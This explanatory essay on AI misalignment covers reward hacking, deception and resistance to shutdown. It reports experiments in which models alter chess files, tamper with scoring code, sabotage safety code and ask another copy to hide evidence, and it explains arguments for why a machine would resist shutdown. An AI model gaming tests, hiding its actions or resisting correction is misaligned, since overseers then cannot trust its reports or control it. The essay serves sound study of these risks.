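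Their own example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue and, with some difficulty, engagement, so they have the machine optimise those two. Welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls. If none of the four can go below zero, welfare is highest, at 20, when each is 5. The machine instead raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, which leaves welfare at about 14.1.

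The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. He imagines a world with two good things, happiness x and beauty y, whose sum is welfare. Neither can be negative, and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If people started with 3 units of each, their welfare falls from 6 to about 4.25. If they started with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to about 4.25. The compactness condition is met in both cases, so it can't be used to predict whether people will lose. It also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a machine could do great harm in such a world.

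Neth proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance. It requires that something the goal omits is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that thing at its minimum is worse than the present one. The town meets this condition because no amount of safety makes up for having no freedom. The condition is also easier to apply to the real world, since people only have to ask whether they could bear to lose the omitted thing entirely. They clearly could not bear to lose breathable air, for example.

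These results concern the long run and don't show how long the harm would take. The review summary from NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, also mentions a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020). Economists, however, have long studied a similar problem in human organisations. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links the problem to their work on principals and agents, in which an employer who rewards what he can measure may get results he did not want.

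An agent may also care partly about what its owner wants. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model of an AI agent that values both its firm's expected profit and its score on an unauthorised task. Each extra unit of effort on that task adds less to the score, so the agent diverts effort only until the lost profit outweighs the gain. Such a system can stop well short of an extreme, although the town's s + 0.9f shows that giving some weight to the right thing is not always enough.

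Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for remedies. In their model, a machine that kept all the omitted attributes constant could do only good, but it is hard to make a machine protect an attribute its makers forgot. They also showed that people can keep improving their situation by revising the goal to cover what they care about most at each moment. This requires that the machine not waste resources or hinder the revisions, and that it change the world slowly enough for people to react. The last requirement is close to what Norbert Wiener had asked for in 1960.

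Neth objects that revising the goal in this way would require people to measure the things they left out because they couldn't measure them. He suggests a less ambitious approach, which is to run the machine, watch whether life is getting better or worse overall, and stop it if life gets worse. The council could do that at s = 50 if it noticed in time and the machine didn't prevent the shutdown.

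### Why a machine might resist being stopped

I. J. Good assumed in 1970 that a machine would want to stay switched on, and the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro later supplied a reason. In "The Basic AI Drives", Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot that only plays chess would be dangerous unless its designers were very careful.

The argument is that a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, while some members of his lecture audiences had stood up, red in the face, and screamed. The robot would also play better with more computing power and with money for chess books and tutors. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that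 it could protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing any one would matter less.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised this as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one such aim. Keeping one's present goals is another, because an agent whose goals change will do less to achieve its present ones. If the owners of the chess robot plan to make it play draughts, it has a reason to stop them, because it would then do less to win at chess. Bostrom thought that keeping its goals mattered even more to a program than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, provided that another copy pursues the same goal.

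He allowed for exceptions, since an agent might change its goals to win others' trust or because it wanted to become a different sort of agent. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to save themselves trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

The reasons the thesis describes can be weak. A robot told to play one game before noon has little use for a fortune, and no use for anything after noon. If its owners scrap every robot that disobeys, it also has a good reason to obey. But that reason disappears once the robot can prevent them from scrapping it, so its good behaviour until then may be little evidence of how it will behave afterwards. How much resistance to expect therefore depends on how far into the future a machine's goal extends, and on what the machine could gain by resisting.

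### Understanding what people want, and wanting it

In 1996 Yudkowsky expected any sufficiently clever mind to become ethical. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" of 2012 contradicts this. The thesis is that, with some qualifications, nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. *Arguing orthogonality published form* suggests that "efficiency" would be a less misleading word.

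Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony on a Tuesday than the slightest ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but such a man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling his operations for Tuesdays. Bostrom also drew support from David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom didn't think the thesis depended on Hume. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

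This argument is a strong reply to the view that intelligence guarantees goodness, but it shows only that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible. Bostrom himself said it doesn't follow that a particular goal would be easy to build in. To argue that such a machine is likely, he added that it would be easier to make an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values. That was plausible when people imagined programmers writing goals by hand, but it is much less obvious for systems that learn from large amounts of human writing.

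*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people safe and happy might shut everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. A common objection is that a machine clever enough to do this would know that nobody had asked for it. The usual reply is that it would know but wouldn't act on that knowledge, because its goal is what its makers wrote down and not what they had in mind.

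This reply works if the makers wrote down a goal before the machine understood what they meant. If a machine already understands people, its makers can try to give it the goal of doing what they mean. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4 could already judge fairly well which outcomes people would approve of, and that Yudkowsky's institute had once treated this as one of the hard parts of the problem. Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was to make it act on them. The record partly supports both men. *Creating Friendly AI* relied on the machine to learn what its programmers meant, but much of Yudkowsky's writing of that period was about how hard it is to say what people value. Barnett's observation weakens the story of the literal-minded genie, but it doesn't settle whether training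 can turn a system's knowledge of what people want into its goal.

### One machine or many

Whether people could correct a bad machine depends on how quickly it gains power relative to everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in November and December 2008 on a blog they shared, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for the sudden rise of an AI that improves itself.

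Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to work in private on a set of tools that help improve one another, until it can take over most of the world's industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people make better computers, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never came close to taking over anything, and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

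Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had helped people without changing their brains, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves its own ability to make improvements. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he also argued that AI projects wrote most of their own code and shared little, much as species do not share genes. One project might therefore get far ahead without the others learning how.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed even about what Yudkowsky was claiming. Hanson took him to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in about a week, which Hanson put at more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth. Yudkowsky said an AI might take some years to reach the critical point, and that its rise from there could take two years without harming his argument. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it.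 Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. In 2011 Hanson said he gave the scenario a small chance and was glad somebody was working on it.

The systems of the 2020s don't fit what either man described. Yudkowsky had expected that a well-designed mind would need little data and that a small team might build it. Large companies built these systems with enormous amounts of data and computing power, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, much as Hanson's view would suggest. But Hanson had also defended Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts one at a time. The successful systems came instead from general methods of learning, which Yudkowsky had thought far more important.

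Other doubts concern how fast and how far a machine's intelligence could grow. Bostrom modelled its rate of growth as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, so growth could accelerate sharply once the machine contributed most of the effort. Brundage reports that the researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster. He also quotes Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that AI might hit a "wall" of complexity that also limits human intelligence. Bengio has since become one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause a catastrophe.

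Gradual growth would mainly weaken the fifth premise, because it would give people time to correct mistakes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2019 that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that people would learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that even a slow rise might take only ten or twenty years, which is not long to solve a hard problem. A better reply is that small failures help only if they resemble the large one. The town's council, for example, had no such warning, because it got only good news until s = 50.

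### Speculation and slow adoption

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer and essayist, attacked Bostrom's book in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He listed six premises that he thought Bostrom needed: minds exist; the brain is ordinary matter; many other kinds of mind are possible; computers can still get much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and it would want to improve itself. He accepted that each sounded reasonable, but thought the conclusion conflicted with what we know about minds. He pointed out that a surgeon can't find the part of his own brain that is good at surgery and operate on it to become a better surgeon, and that people need years of childhood among others before they can do much. He also thought a complex mind would probably have complex motives, so he doubted that it would devote itself to making paperclips.

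The comparison with surgery is weaker than it sounds because a program, unlike a brain, can be copied, altered and tested without risk to the original. Cegłowski had a better point about complex motives, since orthogonality shows only that a brilliant maker of paperclips is possible. But complex motives may still not include any concern for people. Humans have very complex motives, and have wiped out many species without wanting to. His list is also mostly a case against an intelligence explosion and hardly mentions mistakes in the goal. The premises about incomplete goals could be true even without such an explosion.

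Critics often add that the premises in a long chain are unlikely to all be true. If each of the five premises at the start had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. That is a good reason not to be certain of disaster, but a poor reason to ignore the risk, because few people would board a plane with a 33 per cent chance of crashing. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond that AI already does harm, which is true but doesn't make extinction any more likely. Their survey sorts sceptical arguments by the type of mistake the sceptics supposedly make, so it is more useful as a collection of those arguments than as a judgement of them.

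The computer scientist Michael Littman objected that working on the safety of general AI was like designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. This objection is outdated because researchers now have powerful general systems to experiment on. His advice to study safety in context therefore supports the work he was criticising.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more thorough case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and spreading those products through the economy. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers, and they expect advanced AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think the paperclip story assumes that people would hand great power to an unproven system.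 If a machine told to fetch paperclips quickly ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before it ran a factory.

This is a good answer to the worry about a literal-minded machine, because its faults would show up early and do little harm. It is less convincing for a machine that behaves well in small tasks because doing so serves its own ends, or one whose goal works well until it has much more power. It also depends on owners being cautious. Hospitals and airlines usually are, but a software company that is losing customers to a competitor may not be. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their forecast could be wrong, and recommend making society more resilient so that less depends on any single system behaving well.

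### When nobody writes the goal

The argument so far assumes that someone writes a goal and leaves something out. But developers train modern AI systems using a score, which isn't built into the finished system as a goal. Even with a good score, the system may learn to pursue something else, much as the spam filter might learn to throw out all mail in Portuguese.

Yudkowsky already worried about unintended goals in 2008. Listing his positions at the end of the debate with Hanson, he said the default outcome was an AI whose builders had only shallow insight into it. Its values would drift as it improved itself haphazardly, then freeze once it could protect them. In that account, the damage happens when the AI rewrites itself. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the damage happens during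 the original training.

They argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and can't read a system's aims from the numbers set by training. Training that rewards success at long, difficult tasks will favour systems that keep working towards a result despite obstacles, which for practical purposes is what wanting something means. But many different aims would lead to the same good behaviour during training, and developers can't ensure they get the one they intended.

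Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave people a taste for sweet food because sweetness used to be a good sign of energy. People then invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, a chatbot trained to please its users might prefer artificial conversation partners that are easier to please. A superintelligence could use the Earth's resources to get far more of whatever it preferred, and it would not need people. They add that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and that the methods then have to work the first time on a system that could. They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence everywhere.

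This version doesn't need the first premise, so the objection that a machine would understand us doesn't affect it. But it depends on training producing settled aims of the wrong kind, which is hard to establish. All the versions treat an AI as if it were maximising something. Neth makes the same assumption for convenience, but notes that philosophers dispute it. A trained system might instead be a collection of habits that don't add up to one aim, and would then have less reason to push anything to an extreme.

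The comparison with evolution has drawn some of the best criticism. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution shaped people's genes, but each brain then learned by itself for decades. Evolution had no way of detecting or correcting what a person came to value. Developers adjust the network itself, choose what it learns from, test it in thousands of situations and train it again if they dislike the result. That gives them much more influence over a system's aims than evolution had over ours. However, they still judge the system mainly by its behaviour, and a system with the wrong aims might behave well whenever a test seemed likely.

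The philosopher William MacAskill objected, in a short review of the book, that Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from imperfect aims to catastrophic ones. Training very likely won't produce exactly what developers intend, but this doesn't mean that the resulting system will aim for a world without people. In the town example, a small error loses everything when the goal is s + 0.9f, but loses one point in fifty when it is s^0.6 × f^0.4. Yudkowsky has long maintained that human values are so intricate that nearly every error is of the first kind, because the best possible world by almost any other standard would contain nothing we care about. That may be true of a machine that pursues a single standard to the limit, but nobody has shown that training produces such machines.

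Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, focused on the claim that developers get only one try. That claim makes sense if a weak system turns into an overwhelmingly powerful one in a single leap, as Yudkowsky had argued against Hanson. If systems improve step by step, developers can study each one before they build the next, and the last system they can safely test will be fairly similar to the first dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares say their argument doesn't need a leap, because there must be a first system that could win. But their confidence that everyone would die depends on how different that system is from its predecessors, and the book gives little reason to think the difference must be large.

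## Experiments on systems that exploit a badly specified goal

If AI systems improve step by step, developers can look for the predicted faults in the systems they already have. The fault they have studied most is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. In theory, this is to be expected because a strong optimiser sacrifices whatever its score leaves out, but the early cases surprised the experimenters.

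### Early cases, from the 1980s to 2016

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University wrote a program called Eurisko that worked by rules of thumb and could invent new ones. Each rule had a number for its worth, and each new concept carried the name of the rule that had created it. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat once noticed the worth of a new rule rising steadily, as if it had led to a great discovery. The rule had only searched for the most valuable concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

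Eurisko also designed the fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981, partly by exploiting gaps in the rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. An exploit is a fault only if it defeats what the system's owner wanted, and Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so this one was not a fault.

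In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to move over land, selecting those with the highest average speed over ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how he had hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement but got tall, stiff creatures that reached high speeds by falling over. He solved the problem by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

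A corrected measure can also be exploited. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, wanted creatures that jumped, and first measured how high their centre of gravity rose above the ground. Some became towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures with a heavy head on a long pole scored almost ten times better than before by tipping over, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

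In another case, digital organisms passed a test by behaving differently during it. Charles Ofria was studying the organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. He tested every mutant separately and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent, but the population sped up anyway. Ofria had always used the same inputs in the test, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. When he varied the inputs, organisms evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them passed by luck. He finally succeeded by monitoring reproduction in the main population. The organisms had no understanding of the test, but removing only those that reproduced faster during it was enough to produce behavior that looks like deception.

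Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in their field for such stories and chose 32 from 90 submissions. Some describe happier surprises, and others involve coding errors in a simulator rather than a bad measure. Lehman's group thinks the most common surprise in their field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. But people sent in stories because they were striking, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen.

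In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, described the best-known case, a program learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. It was meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

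Suppose a racing boat hits 20 targets a minute, while a circling boat hits three every six seconds, or 30 a minute. Circling then earns a higher score even though the task is to race, so further training will make the program better at circling and never teach it to race. Google DeepMind (2020) explained that rewards along the way can make a task easier to learn, but can also change which strategy earns the most reward.

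### Models that can tell what the user wanted

Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for this behaviour in large language models, which can usually describe what a user wants, than in the boat program, which knew nothing about races. In 2025 researchers began to publish many examples of reward hacking by reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer.

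Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had models play chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the results. In a substantial share of trials, reasoning models including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 altered the game's files instead of losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried this only after a hint that normal play would fail. Because the models couldn't win honestly, the test provides little evidence about how they behave when an honest solution is available.

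METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do without help, found the behaviour in tests it had designed for another purpose. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tampered with the scoring of programming tasks or found the stored answers. METR caught o3 doing this in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks and about 30 per cent of runs on a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, o3 did it in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder.

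METR then checked whether o3 could tell that it was doing something wrong. After o3 had planned one such exploit, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR also added instructions to one task to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat, but these made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent.

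These results bear on the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky over whether a machine that understands people will do what they mean. On at least some tasks, o3 could recognise what the user wanted but did something else. That supports Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people want and wanting to do it, although a model that can judge its plan correctly when asked may not have considered whether the plan matched the user's wishes while making it.

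o3 cheated even though METR gave it no reward for a high score. METR infers that the model learned to cheat in training, where similar behaviour earned rewards. If so, a badly specified score in training can leave a system with a tendency to cheat that persists after the rewards stop.

### What training does

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner tested this idea more broadly, partly because they considered Palisade's chess game a single toy setting. They built eight settings, five of which involved no programming. In one, a customer service model has to give each customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers compared how often it withheld the link from angry and friendly customers, and counted the difference as gaming. In another, a sales model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

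Every leading model the researchers tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. To find out whether reasoning training was responsible, the researchers compared four models with versions of the same models that developers had given such training. In all four pairs, the version with reasoning training gamed its task more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was about 300 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because developers had used many programming tasks in the training.

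The comparison is good evidence that this kind of training increases gaming, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated environments to exploit them, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than willingness. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models with a high and a low reasoning setting gamed more on the high one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

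More worryingly, a system that learns to exploit its training tasks may also learn to misbehave elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could exploit in those ways. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began doing things nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12 per cent of trials. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the study among the evidence that exploitable scores can reinforce sabotage and deception.

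After ordinary safety training on conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. Inoculation prompting, in which the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tasks was acceptable, worked better. The model still learned to exploit them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A likely explanation is that cheating against instructions also teaches a model to be the sort of system that deceives people, while exploiting a task with permission doesn't. The experiment shows that learning to cheat on tasks can lead to wider misbehaviour, but it doesn't show how often this happens in normal development, because the researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chosen tasks that allowed it.

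### How capable was GPT-5.6 Sol?

By June 2026 reward hacking had become frequent enough to spoil a major measurement. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same standard software. It counted as cheating any use of faults in the test environment, or of methods the task didn't allow, to get a better result. The estimate then depended mostly on how METR treated those runs:

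| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The usual rule counts cheating as failure, which may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. When METR left these runs out, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so the middle estimate is almost useless.

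METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Instead, it used other test results from OpenAI and the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The cheating did no harm, but it made the model's capabilities harder for METR to measure. Companies and governments use such measurements to decide which safety precautions a model needs. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR said the review was to check for confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

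### How well the remedies work

Most early researchers fixed the fault by changing how they scored their systems. Sims let his creatures settle before scoring them, and others closed the loophole once they found it. This is probably still the safest method when developers know what the exploit is. METR prefers it to penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, because this also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. OpenAI had already found that models trained with such penalties sometimes cheated in ways that were harder to detect.

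Instructions help in some cases. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting, and this reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had seldom gamed before. METR's instructions to o3 had hardly any effect, but they were more general. A company often can't name the exploit because it doesn't know it when it puts a model to work. In the settings with an impossible task, Nishimura-Gasparian's team also gave models an honest alternative to gaming. When told to skip any data-entry task they couldn't do, every model but Grok gamed less than 3 per cent of the time, and Grok's rate fell to 7 per cent. Offering an alternative worked less well for programming.

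The broadest evidence that such faults can be repaired comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which tested AI systems as safety researchers. The study covered ten faults, including reward hacking, deception, flattery of users and power seeking. For each fault, five copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, used about 30 minutes of computing time to train a small model with it, and chose the next method based on the result. The small models had between two and seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading systems have.

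The researchers tried to make the score hard to exploit, since the agents might do that too. For each fault, they used several tests and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, the same kind of formula as for welfare in the town example. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on one test and none on another, an ordinary average gives it 40 per cent, but a geometric mean gives it zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving results on one test and neglecting the rest. The researchers also kept one test hidden and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

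The leading method for each of the ten faults beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team had also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat these on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. The comparison favours the agents, however, because each person submitted an idea but could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier automated system that also reduced flattery, political bias and responses to harmful requests.

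The method chosen to repair reward hacking lowered the small model's score on a school mathematics test by ten points. It still passed the check on general abilities, which had too few questions to detect a drop of that size. Chen and colleagues also found that agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning the same training in the hope of a luckier score. In ten cases, an agent copied the format of a test into the training data while trying to avoid detection. None of these methods was among those the researchers reported, but they warn that an agent more determined to get a high score might manipulate the tests successfully.

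In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The training raised the model's score on a broad test of behaviour to 65 per cent, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 per cent. This matters because people may one day need weaker systems to correct stronger ones. But the gap in ability was small, and the stronger model did nothing to prevent the training.

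### From these tests to a superintelligence

Some of these experiments almost encourage the behaviour they measure. Palisade's models faced an opponent they couldn't beat, and in one of Nishimura-Gasparian's settings the model is told which wrong answer will score best. METR's results are harder to dismiss, because it designed its tasks to measure ability and tried to make them hard to cheat on. It also paid people to do the tasks, paying more for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated as the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions they used them.

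Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found only a few written remarks suggesting that a model had done so, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and developers often hide much of its reasoning. A model that recognises a test might behave better because somebody is probably watching, or it might treat the test as a puzzle in which any solution counts. METR's supposedly high-stakes task was artificial enough that o3 might have recognised it as a test.

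The experiments strongly support the claim that capable systems exploit faulty measures, even when they can recognise what people wanted. The central fear also requires a machine that people can't correct, and nobody has tested a superintelligence. In all the repair experiments, people could inspect the model, change its training and try again. METR called the cheating in its 2025 cases "relatively benign" because the exploits were obvious and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. But exploits can reach systems outside the test, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

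METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI could also detect something worse. But in some of the incidents that OpenAI reported, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ofria faced this problem when his organisms stopped reproducing in the test, and he discovered what had happened only because he could still watch them outside it.

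## Harm from deployed software given a bad rule or target

Public inquiries, company post-mortems and field studies describe harm from deployed software. Some of this harm was severe, but not all of it came from a bad rule.

### A coding error: the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. It could send a weak electron beam straight into the patient, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Leveson's *Medical Devices* recounts that the machines gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and that all six died or were seriously injured.

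Feitelson's lecture *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* traces the overdoses to race conditions in reading the operator's input. A race condition is a coding error that appears only when two things happen in an unlucky order. For example, if an operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds, the Therac-25 could fire the strong beam with the metal target out of the way.

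The fault was hard to find because it appeared rarely. In December 1985 a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel stripes of reddened skin after a treatment, and the hospital went on treating her with the same machine. Nobody acknowledged the malfunction until they understood the later accidents. In 1986 a hospital physicist in Texas and the machine's operator reproduced the error by retyping the entries quickly. Early the next year, American and Canadian regulators told hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine until the manufacturer had made permanent changes, including adding safety devices that didn't depend on the software.

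The Therac-25 accidents often come up in discussions of dangerous AI, but they did not result from a bad goal. The designers wanted the machine to deliver the dose the operator entered, and it failed to do so. Leveson and Turner (1993) considered the case unusual for this reason, writing in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions or situations the requirements handle badly.

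### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example of software following a bad rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it for ten months, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

An Australian's right to income support depends on what they earn each fortnight. The tax office knew only what each employer had paid a person over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Under Robodebt, the welfare department compared the employer's figure with the earnings the person had declared, and asked them to go online and explain any difference. If the person didn't reply, or only confirmed the total, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid.

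Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in six months, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other six months. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while she was on the benefit, so she was entitled to all of it. But the system averages her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight, and calculates that she was entitled to only $50 a fortnight. Over the 13 fortnights she received the benefit, that makes an overpayment of $5,850. She doesn't owe this money, but the department adds a 10 per cent penalty to the supposed debt.

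The rule did not account for the way poor people's earnings go up and down, which is why many of them need the benefit. It also required recipients to disprove the debt. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many people had moved and never received the department's letter. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could have expected the system to use averaging for most of the rest. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people to reply online.

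Before Robodebt, officers had checked about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. The system was designed to average income, but it also had coding errors that sometimes deleted income people had declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name appeared in two forms.

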